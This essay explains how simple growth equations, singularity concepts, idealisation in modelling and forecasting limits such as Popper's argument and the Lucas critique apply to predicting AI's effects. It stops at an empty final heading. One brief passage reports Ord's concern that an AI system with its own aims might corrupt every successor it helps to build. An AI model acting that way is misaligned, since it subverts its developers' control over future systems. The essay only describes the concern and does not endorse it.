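# Simplified mathematical models of society and technology as a way of forecasting the effects of AI

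## What a simplified model of society is

A simplified mathematical model of society describes a country, or all of humanity, with a handful of quantities and a few equations that link them. The usual quantities are the number of people, the value of what they produce each year and the stock of useful ideas. Demographers, physicists and economists have worked with such models for decades. Some economists and AI researchers now use them to ask what will happen as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more human work, including scientific research.

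The alternative to a simplified model is a detailed account. A historian writing one about the past two centuries of growth would cover steam engines, patent law, wars and particular firms. An analyst using one to forecast the effects of AI would follow the laboratories, the chip factories and the bills before parliaments. Simplified models leave all of this out. The people who build them hope that a few equations can still forecast AI's effects better than a detailed account can, because they think that most events, however large they look at the time, make little difference to society's path over many decades. Critics doubt that society is regular enough for that.

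### One equation and its shapes

A model is a set of assumptions precise enough to calculate with. Its variables are quantities that can change over time, such as population. Its parameters are numbers that the modeller holds fixed, usually after estimating them from data. A feedback loop exists when a variable affects its own rate of change, directly or through other variables. For example, more people produce more inventions, which raise harvests, and larger harvests feed more people.

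Much of the literature grows out of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is any measure of society's size or technology, such as population, yearly output or the capability of the best AI system, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant k scales that speed, and r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, the speed stays the same if r = 0, doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) starts from this equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to analyse AI systems that help to build their successors, and economists use similar equations for the growth of knowledge.

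Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate at any time, kA^(r−1). If A equals 1 today and k is 0.03, growth starts at 3% a year whatever the value of r.

If r = 1, the growth rate stays at 3% forever, so A grows exponentially. It doubles about every 23 years and reaches roughly 2.7 after 33 years.

If r = 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to A, so it is 3% when A is 1, 6% when A is 2, and 30% when A is 10. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3, and the third 4.2. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 33.3 years, at which point A becomes infinite. The formula is A = 1/(1 − 0.03t), where t is the number of years from now. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and the date at which A becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity.

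Any r above 1 produces a singularity, but the date depends heavily on r. When A starts at 1, the date is 1/(k(r − 1)) years away. With r = 1.1, that is 333 years instead of 33. For r between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential but never stops.

Real processes often run out of room, and for these modellers add a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the term shrinks towards zero and the curve flattens, giving the S shape of logistic growth. The table compares the three shapes, with a ceiling of 10 for the logistic curve.

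| Years from now | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) | Logistic (ceiling of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 20.1 | no value | 6.9 |

After ten years the three curves are within about 10% of one another, which is less than the error in many historical estimates of population or output. A forecaster in year 10 would therefore have trouble telling which curve society was on. Ord argues more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that growth will run to a singularity, unless the modeller already has strong reasons to believe in a particular form of equation.

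Some growth falls in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic. If A multiplied by its logarithm replaces A^r in the equation, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A remains finite at every date. Growth whose percentage rate rises without limit is called superexponential, and hyperbolic growth is the kind that reaches infinity in finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and reserves the term "AI singularity" for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date.

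Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the choice of units. Elo scores, the standard ratings for chess players, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo but exponentially in the more basic measure. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm.

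### How modellers read the infinity

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a curve on which world population became infinite in November 2026. Such a curve must fail before it reaches that date, as the people who use these equations acknowledge. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. In his survey *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among nine meanings of "singularity" and adds that few people, if any, find it plausible.

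Modellers treat the date at which the equation reaches infinity as a deadline. Before then, some factor that the equation leaves out must become strong enough to change the path. Sandberg compares this with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, whose equations also reach infinity in places. Physicists treat those places as the limits of each theory and rely on it elsewhere.

Some economists want to exclude such curves from the start. Sandberg discusses a 2007 paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who set two conditions for a plausible model of how knowledge grows. Knowledge must not become infinite at any finite date in the future, and it must not have been zero at any finite date in the past. Growth with r = 2 fails the first condition, and growth with r = ½ fails the second, since in the worked example A would have been zero 67 years ago. Only r = 1, which gives steady exponential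 growth, meets both. Sandberg replies that a highly abstract model does not have to hold for all time. This seems right, and exponential growth needs the same allowance. Even a civilisation that spread through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grew only with the cube of time, so its use of resources could not grow exponentially for ever. Economists still sensibly use exponentials for shorter periods.

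If the equation is right until A reaches its real limit, however, reading the singularity as a deadline gives useful information about timing but almost none about where society ends up. In the example with r = 2, the time left before the singularity is always 33.3 years divided by A, so A passes 10 with 3.3 years to go, 100 with four months to go and 1,000 with twelve days to go. Whether the real limit is 10 or 1,000 therefore changes the end date by about three years and the level A reaches by a factor of a hundred.

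The missing factor could also be a cap on the percentage growth rate rather than a ceiling, a possibility Ord considers. If nothing could grow by more than 30% a year, the curve in the example would follow the hyperbola until A reached 10 and then grow exponentially, doubling every 2.3 years without levelling off.

### From a remark to a family of models

The use of "singularity" for a turning point in history goes back to *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) memorial essay on his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if history were heading for "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark included no equation or date for the singularity.

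In the same essay, Ulam wrote that most of the guesses that von Neumann, who knew a great deal of history, made about the Second World War and the political events leading to it were correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too exclusively rational a view of historical events, possibly because of an "over-formalized" use of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice that von Neumann had helped to create. One person's record is only limited evidence about formal reasoning as a way of forecasting.

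In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for the acceleration, in which machines that surpass people at every intellectual task design still better machines. The term "technological singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, where it means a point at which "our old models must be discarded". For Vinge, then, the singularity is mainly a limit on what anyone can foresee.

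By the time of Sandberg's survey, "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop the word. Sandberg listed nine, including accelerating change, self-improving technology, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth begins to slow. He then reviewed the mathematical models others had proposed, from theories of economic growth to equations for cities. He considered the most solid finding to be that even slightly increasing returns, meaning an r a little above 1, can produce radical growth in these models. He noted that models with this property are easy to write down, and that the real issue is whether any of them closely matches the world. He also warned that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting models that contain one.

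Sandberg defends the models mainly because "they force us to show our assumptions". He suggests that their predictions may matter less than how the outcome changes when an assumption changes. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil derived a curve for world knowledge that grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. He multiplied the speed of technological progress, which is proportional to existing knowledge, by the amount of computing resources, which rises at a fixed exponential rate. Sandberg asked why computing resources should not also depend on knowledge. If they rose in proportion to it, the product would be proportional to knowledge squared, which is the case r = 2, and the curve would have a singularity. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that computing resources grow independently of knowledge, which is easier to notice in the equations, where it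 is a single term, than in his prose.

Another objection is that such models presuppose technological determinism, the view that technology follows a fixed course whatever people decide. Sandberg answers that population models also leave out individual decisions, and nobody accuses demographers of biological determinism. Large numbers of unpredictable choices can add up to a stable trend. This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that technology follows such a trend.

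### Forecasts and conditional results

People use these models in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to derive a conditional result, which is what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, if r is 2, k is 3% and nothing else intervenes, A becomes infinite in 33 years. No observation could refute this, because it is mathematics. The other is to forecast what will happen. To turn the conditional result into a forecast, the modeller must also assume that A measures the right thing, that the estimates of r and k are and will remain accurate, and that no omitted factor takes over before the date in question. Events can prove any of these assumptions wrong.

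A model published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 illustrates the difference. It describes a research community of people and machines that keeps making computing cheaper, which lets it buy more machine researchers. In Sandberg's worked version, at one rate of spending on AI, the singularity comes between four and five years after machines approach human ability at research. At a hundredth of that rate, it takes roughly 21 years. The model doesn't predict when machines will approach human ability, so neither figure gives a date for the singularity.

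Conditional results can be useful even when they don't predict what will happen. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008), a lecture by a builder of computer simulations of societies, lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to make a model, including explaining events, finding the most important uncertainties and deciding what data to collect. The theory of plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict the day of the next one. Similarly, a growth equation might explain why progress sped up in the past but be useless for predicting when future changes will happen.

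Epstein also argues that nobody can avoid using models. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is relying on one, usually with hidden assumptions and a consistency nobody has checked, so the only choice is whether to write it down. This is a good reply to people who reject equations but make confident projections of their own. However, it does not show that the written model will forecast better. An experienced observer may know things that no one has managed to put into an equation, and only comparing track records can show whether the observer or the model forecasts better.

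Current models of AI mix the two uses. The research organisation Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a model that links spending on AI to computing power, computing power to the share of work that machines can do, and automation back to output and further spending. Users can change the parameters on a website and see how the results change. Epoch AI acknowledges that evidence for the values of many key parameters is still very limited. The model's output is therefore best read as conditional on its assumptions, even when it is a growth rate for a particular year.

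### Which effects of AI the models cover

The models deal mostly with quantities that economists already measure or would like to. One is the pace of research. Ord, for example, uses equations to ask how fast A, the capability of AI systems, can rise. Another is total output, the main focus of *GATE*. Only some models include wages. Sandberg describes one by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines first make human workers more productive, but once the machines become cheap enough to replace people, wages fall along with the price of computers. *GATE* has no wages or prices because it treats the economy as if a single benevolent planner made every investment decision on behalf of one representative household.

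Simplified models usually leave out two things people worry about a great deal, who will hold power and whether AI systems will behave as their makers intend. Ord describes both in words. A system with its own aims might corrupt every system it helps to build, and a developer a few months ahead of its rivals might end up far ahead of them. Ord's equations don't include these dangers, because a single number for capability doesn't show who controls it or for what purpose.

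Some economists address such questions. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists decision-making power and safety risks among nine challenges for the field, alongside growth, innovation and income distribution. The same three economists edited *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies whose subjects include the rising concentration of power.

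Leaving out who holds power could affect even a forecast of output. In its description of *GATE*, Epoch AI warns that assuming a single planner may misrepresent the pace of AI progress, because real laboratories compete with one another, and a firm with enough market power might hold back a capability or rush its release.

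## When a variable can safely be left out

A variable is irrelevant to a forecast if leaving it out does not noticeably worsen that forecast. Modellers who leave market power out of a growth model, for example, assume that it will not change the path of output much. An irrelevant variable may still be a real cause, and people may care about it a great deal. A famine that kills half a million people is a catastrophe, but it changes a forecast of world population in 2100 by less than 0.01%. A forecast for the country where it happens would have to include it.

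### Four reasons for leaving things out

Individual differences often average out. Suppose each person in a town of 10,000 has a 1% chance of dying in a given year, independently of everyone else. The expected number of deaths is 100, and the actual number typically differs from that by about 10, or 10%. In a country of 10 million, the expected number is 100,000 and the typical deviation is about 315, or 0.3%. A demographer can therefore use the death rate and leave out individual medical histories.

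This calculation depends heavily on deaths being independent. If epidemics and hard winters create a correlation of just 0.0001 between any two people's deaths, the typical deviation for the country rises from 315 to about 10,000, and a larger population would not shrink it in percentage terms. Averaging would also work less well if millions of people took advice from the same few AI systems, because they would share those systems' mistakes.

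Other variables change so fast that a model can replace them with the value at which they settle. Take a farming society in which the population N drifts towards F, the number of people the land can feed, and closes about 2% of the gap each year:

dN/dt = (F − N)/50

If better farming raises F by 0.05% a year, N stays about 2.4% below F, so a modeller can drop the equation for N and set N equal to F. But if F grows by 2% a year, N ends up at half of F, even though people respond to the gap as before. The shortcut depends on N adjusting much faster than F grows, so it could work for thousands of years and then fail because F started growing faster.

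A variable can also be left out when its effect is too small to matter. Economists often assume that a country has no exports or imports, which is false of every real country. Mäki (2019) points out in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* that this assumption can stand for several claims that may well be true. The modeller may mean that the country's trade is too small to affect the question being studied, or that the model applies only to countries that trade very little. The modeller may also mean that including trade would make the mathematics unmanageable, or that a later version will include it. Leaving trade out because it makes the mathematics easier gives no reason to believe the results.

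Mäki reads John Stuart Mill's 1836 account of economics as a claim about negligible effects. The only motives Mill's economic theory includes are the desire for wealth, the dislike of work and the taste for immediate enjoyment. That may be adequate for grain merchants, but Mill did not expect the theory to apply where wealth is not people's main aim.

The most ambitious reason for leaving out a variable is that very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice, 2018) describes how physicists study fluids with a "lattice gas". Its point particles move along a grid in one of six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide in certain ways. Real fluids aren't built like this, but with enough particles the simulation reproduces many of the ways they flow.

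Philosophers call such a stripped-down description a minimal model. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that the lattice gas explains fluids because a further argument shows that both belong to a class of systems that must behave the same way at large scales, whatever their details. In their view, the explanation does not come from features that the lattice gas and fluids have in common. Physicists get the further argument from renormalisation, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly redescribes a system at a coarser scale to find which details stop mattering.

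The spread of new things by contact is a social parallel. A hybrid seed, a slang word and a phone app have little in common, but if people pick each one up from existing users, and the number of possible users is limited, its use will roughly follow the S-shaped logistic curve.

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming the view they reject, in which shared features provide the explanation. The social example seems to support Lange, since the seed, the word and the app all spread by contact and have a limited pool of users. Whoever is right, a forecaster still needs grounds for ignoring the remaining differences. Physicists have shown mathematically that they can ignore such differences between fluids, but nobody has shown the same for economic growth. The idea that steam engines and AI systems are interchangeable details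 of one long growth process therefore depends mainly on how well a single equation fits the past.

### Simplifying for now and simplifying for good

An idealisation is a deliberate simplification or distortion in a model. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguishes Galilean from minimalist idealisation. Scientists use Galilean idealisation to make a problem solvable, and expect to restore the detail later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that make a difference and don't plan to add the rest. His example of the minimalist kind is the usual explanation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume. The explanation assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they did not, so adding the collisions would not improve the explanation.

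The assumption that a country does not trade is Galilean if the modeller plans to add trade later, and minimalist if the modeller thinks trade makes no difference.

The distinction affects how much to trust a forecast. A modeller who makes a Galilean idealisation concedes that the missing detail may matter, so forecasts from the current version are provisional. A minimalist claims that the detail does not matter, and needs evidence for that claim now. The single planner in *GATE* looks like a Galilean idealisation, because Epoch AI itself warns about it.

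### When a real cause makes a forecast worse

There is also a statistical reason to leave out a variable, even one that affects the outcome. Adding a variable usually means estimating its coefficient, which is how much the outcome changes when the variable rises by one. If the data are few or noisy, the estimate will be poor, and its error will carry over into the forecast.

Suppose the true relationship is

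y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

where the noise has variance s² and the predictors x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated. The modeller has n past observations, in which x₂ had variance v.

Leaving out x₂ means losing the part of y that it explains, which adds b₂²v to the expected squared error of the forecast. Keeping x₂ means estimating b₂, and the variance of that estimate is about s²/(nv). To find how much this adds to the forecast's squared error, multiply by v, the typical squared distance of x₂ from its average. The result is s²/n. Since v cancels, an extra coefficient costs about the same whichever variable it belongs to. Leaving x₂ out gives the better forecast when

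b₂²v < s²/n

With 24 observations and s² = 1, the threshold is 1/24, or about 0.042. A cause with a coefficient of 1 and a past standard deviation of 0.1 explains a variance of 1² × 0.1² = 0.01. This is well below the threshold, so the modeller should leave the cause out even though it is real.

*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2018) gives slightly fuller formulas, which also count the errors in the other coefficients. The exact threshold becomes s²/(n + 2), or 0.038 in this example, because an omitted cause adds to the noise and makes the remaining coefficients harder to estimate. By these formulas, dropping the cause reduces the expected squared error from 1.125 to 1.094, or about 3%. One unnecessary variable therefore does little harm, but a model with dozens of them and only 24 observations would forecast badly. This is one reason simple methods have often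 done well in forecasting contests.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) gives a version of the rule for dropping several variables at once. Leaving variables out tends to improve predictions when the data are noisy, when the omitted variables have small coefficients or have varied little, when there are few observations, and when the predictors are strongly correlated.

Shmueli also describes a case from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users of a film-rental service would rate films. One leading team added information about each film, such as its actors and director. The team was sure that this explained some of the users' behaviour, but it did not improve models that were already well tuned. Presumably the users' past ratings already reflected most of this information.

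A model can forecast well without having the causes right. A simpler model that describes the world less accurately can forecast better than a more accurate one just because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

### A variable that has never moved

Suppose the cause in the example, which used to vary by about 0.1, later moves by 3. A forecast that leaves it out will be off by 3, which is three times the standard deviation of the noise.

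Keeping the variable would have made the forecast even worse. It varied so little in the 24 observations that the estimate of its coefficient has a standard error of about 2. Multiplied by a move of 3, that gives a typical miss of about 6. Castle and colleagues show more generally that if the forecaster knows the variable's new value, a big move doesn't change the threshold for keeping it, because the move magnifies the error from omission and the error from a bad estimate in the same proportion. If nobody foresees the move, the error it causes is much larger than any difference between the two models. Castle and colleagues caution that keeping a variable with no real effect can make forecasts worse if that variable later shifts.

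The threshold therefore protects a forecaster from bad estimates but not from change. Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that sudden shifts in the economy are the main reason forecasters missed the Great Recession and earlier downturns, and that mistakes in choosing the model do relatively little harm without such shifts. To prepare for a shift, the modeller in the example would need to estimate the coefficient from evidence other than those 24 observations. If an experiment gave an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.2, the typical forecast error from this source would fall from 6 to 0.6.

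The share of research done by machines is an extreme case of the same problem. It was near zero for all of recorded history, so it explains almost none of the variation in past growth. A modeller who applied the threshold to historical data would drop it, however many observations there were. Even if they kept it, they could not estimate its coefficient, because the standard error grows without limit as the variable's past variation shrinks to zero. Ten thousand years of population and output figures therefore contain almost no direct evidence about what happens when machines do half of all research.

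When economists say "other things being equal", they may be assuming that a factor is absent, that it is too weak to matter, or that it is present but constant. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) takes this distinction from Boumans. A weak factor and a powerful one that never changed look the same in historical data, because neither explains any of the variation. A modeller could therefore mistake the machine share for a weak factor when it has only been constant.

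A forecaster can estimate the effect of a variable that has not changed by using the coefficient of one that has. The number of human researchers has risen a great deal, so its effect on progress can be estimated. If machine research simply adds to human research, as some equations for automated research assume, the same coefficient applies to both.

Even then, the effect of the machine share is far from linear. Let m be that share, and assume that the number of human researchers is fixed and that human and machine research add up. Total research effort is then 1/(1 − m) times the human effort. A rise in m from 0 to 0.1 increases the total by 11%, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it tenfold. A forecaster who had accurate data on the first of these changes and extended it in a straight line would expect total effort to have doubled by the time m reached 0.9, when it would actually be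 ten times as large.

### Can a modeller change one part and trust the rest?

Adding machine researchers to an old growth equation only makes sense if the rest of the equation still holds. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) gives reasons to doubt that the parts of a model are independent in this way. The usual defence of an idealised model is that it succeeds because of its accurate parts, while its false parts distort only things that don't matter. For example, the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value.

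According to Rice, this defence assumes that the relevant features of the real system can be separated from the irrelevant ones, that the accurate parts of the model can be separated from the inaccurate ones, and that the accurate parts correspond to the relevant features. Rice argues that many of the best scientific models do not meet these conditions.

One of Rice's examples is a model of eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic winter. The ducks often dive most at the start and end of the tidal cycle, when currents are strong and diving is least rewarding. In the model, by Heath and colleagues (2010), a duck chooses each minute whether to dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice. When the model included digestion and the whole tidal cycle, the most efficient strategy matched the observed behaviour well.

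However, to treat that strategy as a product of evolution, models of this kind typically assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring identical to their parents and constant selection pressures. These assumptions distort natural selection, the process the explanation relies on. The false assumption of a single planner in *GATE* raises a similar difficulty, because it is central to the mechanism that drives automation.

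Rice thinks such models can still explain, because systems that differ in their details can share large-scale patterns. The objection is also weaker against some forecasts than against explanations, since a forecaster needs accurate results and can test the whole model on data not used to fit it. Shmueli points out that sailors long navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre of the universe.

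The objection is much stronger when forecasters change one term of a model and rely on the rest. Ptolemy's system was good enough for steering a ship but would not have helped anyone send a probe to Mars. Forecasters take this kind of risk when they fit an equation to human history and then add machine researchers to it.

Knuuttila and Morgan raise a related problem with simplifying now and restoring the detail later. The omitted factors may be numerous, hard to list and dependent on one another, so that adding them changes what is already in the model. For instance, a modeller who brings trade into a model of a closed economy has to rebuild the model, not just add a term for exports. Domestic prices now depend on foreign ones, and firms can move production abroad, so a coefficient estimated without trade may no longer apply.

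Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that modellers cannot restore all the missing detail, because nobody has a complete description of the world. They argue that scientists can still check an idealisation by showing that the model is close enough to something more realistic for a given purpose and range of conditions. Their examples come from physics, but the same checks are possible for models of society.

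One way to check whether a variable can be left out is to vary a parameter within a family of models. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. The later van der Waals equation has a parameter for each, and becomes the ideal gas law as both approach zero. Comparing the two equations shows that the ideal gas law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. The same check works for the exponential and logistic curves in the previous section's table. With a ceiling of 10, the curves differ by 4% after ten years but nearly threefold after a hundred, so a forecaster can ignore the ceiling only while society is far below it.

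Another way to test whether a variable can be left out is to compare models of different kinds. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that the infinities at their centres, called singularities, were a by-product of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. An economist could similarly replace one representative household with a simulation of millions of different ones and check whether the model still predicts the same growth path. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both models shared some other false assumption.

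Luo and Chua also count comparison with measurements as a way to justify a simplification. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom wrongly had the electron circling the nucleus in fixed orbits. But its value for the Rydberg constant, which determines the colours of light hydrogen emits, was close to the one already measured, and this was one of the main reasons physicists initially adopted the model.

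None of these checks needs a complete description of the world, but each supports a model only under the conditions it covers. Modellers can vary the parameters of an equation for automated research, or compare it with other models, before any automation happens. But they can compare it with measurements only up to the highest share of research that machines have done so far. A single field where machines already did most of the research would extend that range, but the coefficient measured there might not apply to the whole economy.

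## Arguments that the course of society cannot be calculated

Some critics argue that no choice of variables would let anyone calculate society's course, because people make discoveries, change their behaviour when the rules change and react to forecasts about themselves. Some of these arguments count against every detailed forecast of history. Others count only against forecasts for a particular date or forecasts that extend past a change in the rules or mechanisms that produced the past data.

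### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general argument in his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" Popper meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns that let social scientists predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument, which has two premises and a conclusion at its core:

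1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to dispute. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

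Popper briefly defends the second premise by arguing that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. A fast computer might work out in advance what a slower one will find, but a society that owns the fast computer would then already have the result.

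However, a forecaster may be able to predict how fast discoveries will come without knowing what they will be. Similarly, a mathematician can use the prime number theorem to estimate that about 36,000 of the million whole numbers just above a trillion are prime, but has to test the numbers to find out which ones. Growth equations such as dA/dt = kA^r likewise include the amount of technology but not what it does, and many technologies have improved at fairly steady rates.

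This reply weakens the second premise but leaves much of Popper's case standing. Forecasters of research have only a trend to rely on, with no equivalent of the mathematicians' theorem about primes. Popper insisted that trends are not laws, because they can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change, and he named technical progress as a trend that people mistake for a law. A discovery can itself change those conditions, as a method for automating research would. The effects of a discovery also depend on what it is. With a better estimate of the pace of progress in farming, Malthus might have been right about food, but that estimate would not have helped him foresee the later fall in fertility.

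Popper accepted conditional predictions about society but rejected unconditional prophecies. Astronomers can turn conditional predictions into prophecies of eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions. Modern society has neither property. Popper's preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, also limits the argument to developments that new knowledge may influence. The argument still covers most of what AI forecasters care about, since the growth of knowledge is often their main variable.

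The argument therefore rules out any forecast that depends on the content of future discoveries. It does not rule out conditional results. It also allows a forecast of total output for a given year, provided no discovery changes the pace of progress before then. McDonough reads Popper as allowing economists some confidence about the next few years but none about the next fifty or a hundred. Builders of simplified models hope for nearly the reverse, because they expect short-term disturbances to cancel out over the long run.

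### When people respond to new rules

A forecast can also fail without any new discovery. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people's decisions depend on what they expect. When a government changes its rules, expectations change, and so do the statistical relationships that economists estimated under the old rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

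One of Lucas's cases is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. If a machine costs $1,000 and a firm pays 14% a year for capital, then without the credit the firm has spent $1,140 by the end of the year, including $140 for capital. The machine loses 15% of its value to wear each year, so it is then worth $850, and the year's use has cost the firm $290.

Suppose the government introduces a permanent 10% credit. The firm now pays $900, or $1,026 with the cost of capital. The used machine is worth only $765, because next year's buyers can also get new machines at 10% off. A year's use costs $261, $29 less than before.

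Suppose instead that the credit lasts one year at a time and returns after an average of five years without it. In a year with the credit, the firm again spends $1,026, but next year's buyers will get no discount, so the used machine is worth $850 and a year's use costs $176. In a year without the credit, it has a one-in-five chance of returning the next year. This lowers the expected value of the used machine to $833 and raises the cost of a year's use to $307. Switching the credit on therefore saves the firm $131, about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit did.

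In Lucas's model, the number of machines that firms want rises in proportion to this saving. If a permanent credit made them want 100 more machines, an economist relying on that figure would also forecast 100 for the temporary credit, but firms would actually want about 450. The firms' technology and aims are the same in both cases. Lucas was criticising estimates by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, which treated every tax change as permanent. He added that the gap would probably be smaller if firms took more than a year to adjust.

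The critique rules out carrying old coefficients across a change of regime, but not all forecasting. Lucas thought the critique only occasionally mattered in the short term. He also thought economists could forecast the effects of a new rule if the public understood it and the model included people's reasons for acting as they do.

The critique applies more to some parts of a growth model than to others. If AI companies expect no limits on computing, an estimate of how quickly they increase their spending on it could fail as soon as they expected a legal cap, since they might rush to buy chips before the cap took effect. The amount of computation a given chip performs per unit of energy would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on what the companies expect.

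Lucas also explained why a model's accuracy in the short term is weak evidence of its accuracy in the long term. He described models whose coefficients drift at random. Suppose an economy's growth rate starts at 3% and moves up or down by about 0.2 percentage points each year. A forecaster who assumes 3% forever will typically miss next year's output by 0.2%, output in 25 years by about 15%, and output in a century by a factor of three.

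### Forecasts that change the outcome

People respond to forecasts as well as to rules, so a forecast can change what happens. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not alter its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank that was sound until a rumour spread that it could not pay its depositors. They rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true.

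Merton called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". McDonough's example is Karl Marx's forecast of socialist revolution. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what was predicted to cause their overthrow and change their practices to prevent it.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, may have been partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers drew up joint roadmaps that turned the trend into targets for particular years. A firm that expected its rivals to meet the targets had a strong reason to spend what was needed to keep up. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without these targets. The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that technological trends continue regardless of what people believe about them.

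Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose 100,000 people would catch flu if nobody published a forecast, and for every 1,000 cases in a published forecast, people take precautions that prevent 500. A forecast of F cases then results in 100,000 − 0.5F cases. If the forecast is 100,000, only 50,000 people fall ill, but a forecast of 66,667 comes true.

In other situations no published forecast can be right. Suppose the government closes schools whenever the published forecast is above 50,000 cases, and closing them cuts the number of cases from 100,000 to 20,000. Any published forecast above 50,000 leads to 20,000 cases, and any other leads to 100,000. An unpublished forecast of 100,000 would be right, because the schools would stay open.

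Such reactions rule out some public forecasts, but only where people can change the outcome and choose to. Forecasts that give a date are especially vulnerable, because people then know how long they have to act. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* argues that the prospect of a technological singularity changes behaviour whether or not one ever comes. A widely believed forecast of rapid AI progress could speed progress up by attracting investment or slow it down by prompting regulation, and the simple growth equations have no term for either effect.

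### Vinge's horizon

In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that once minds more intelligent than ours drive events, our present knowledge and experience may no longer be enough to predict what follows. Sandberg calls this point a prediction horizon. Vinge compared the change to the step from animals to humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

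This is an argument against forecasting across a change of regime, not against forecasting when the change will come. Vinge himself expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

Some forecasts seem possible even beyond the horizon. Someone who plays chess against a program rated 400 Elo points higher cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the ratings imply that the human will score only about 9% of the points. Physical limits would also still apply, so no AI system could send a signal faster than light. The chess forecast, however, depends on knowing that the program is trying to win. A forecaster who did not know a superhuman system's goals could say much less about the society it would produce.

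*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a reason for caution about dating Vinge's horizon by the singularity of a hyperbolic curve, the point where the curve becomes infinite. The paper's models leave out the external limits that would slow growth, so the date of the singularity has practically nothing to do with when a slowdown will come. Some of the estimated dates also have wide margins of error.

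### Small errors that grow

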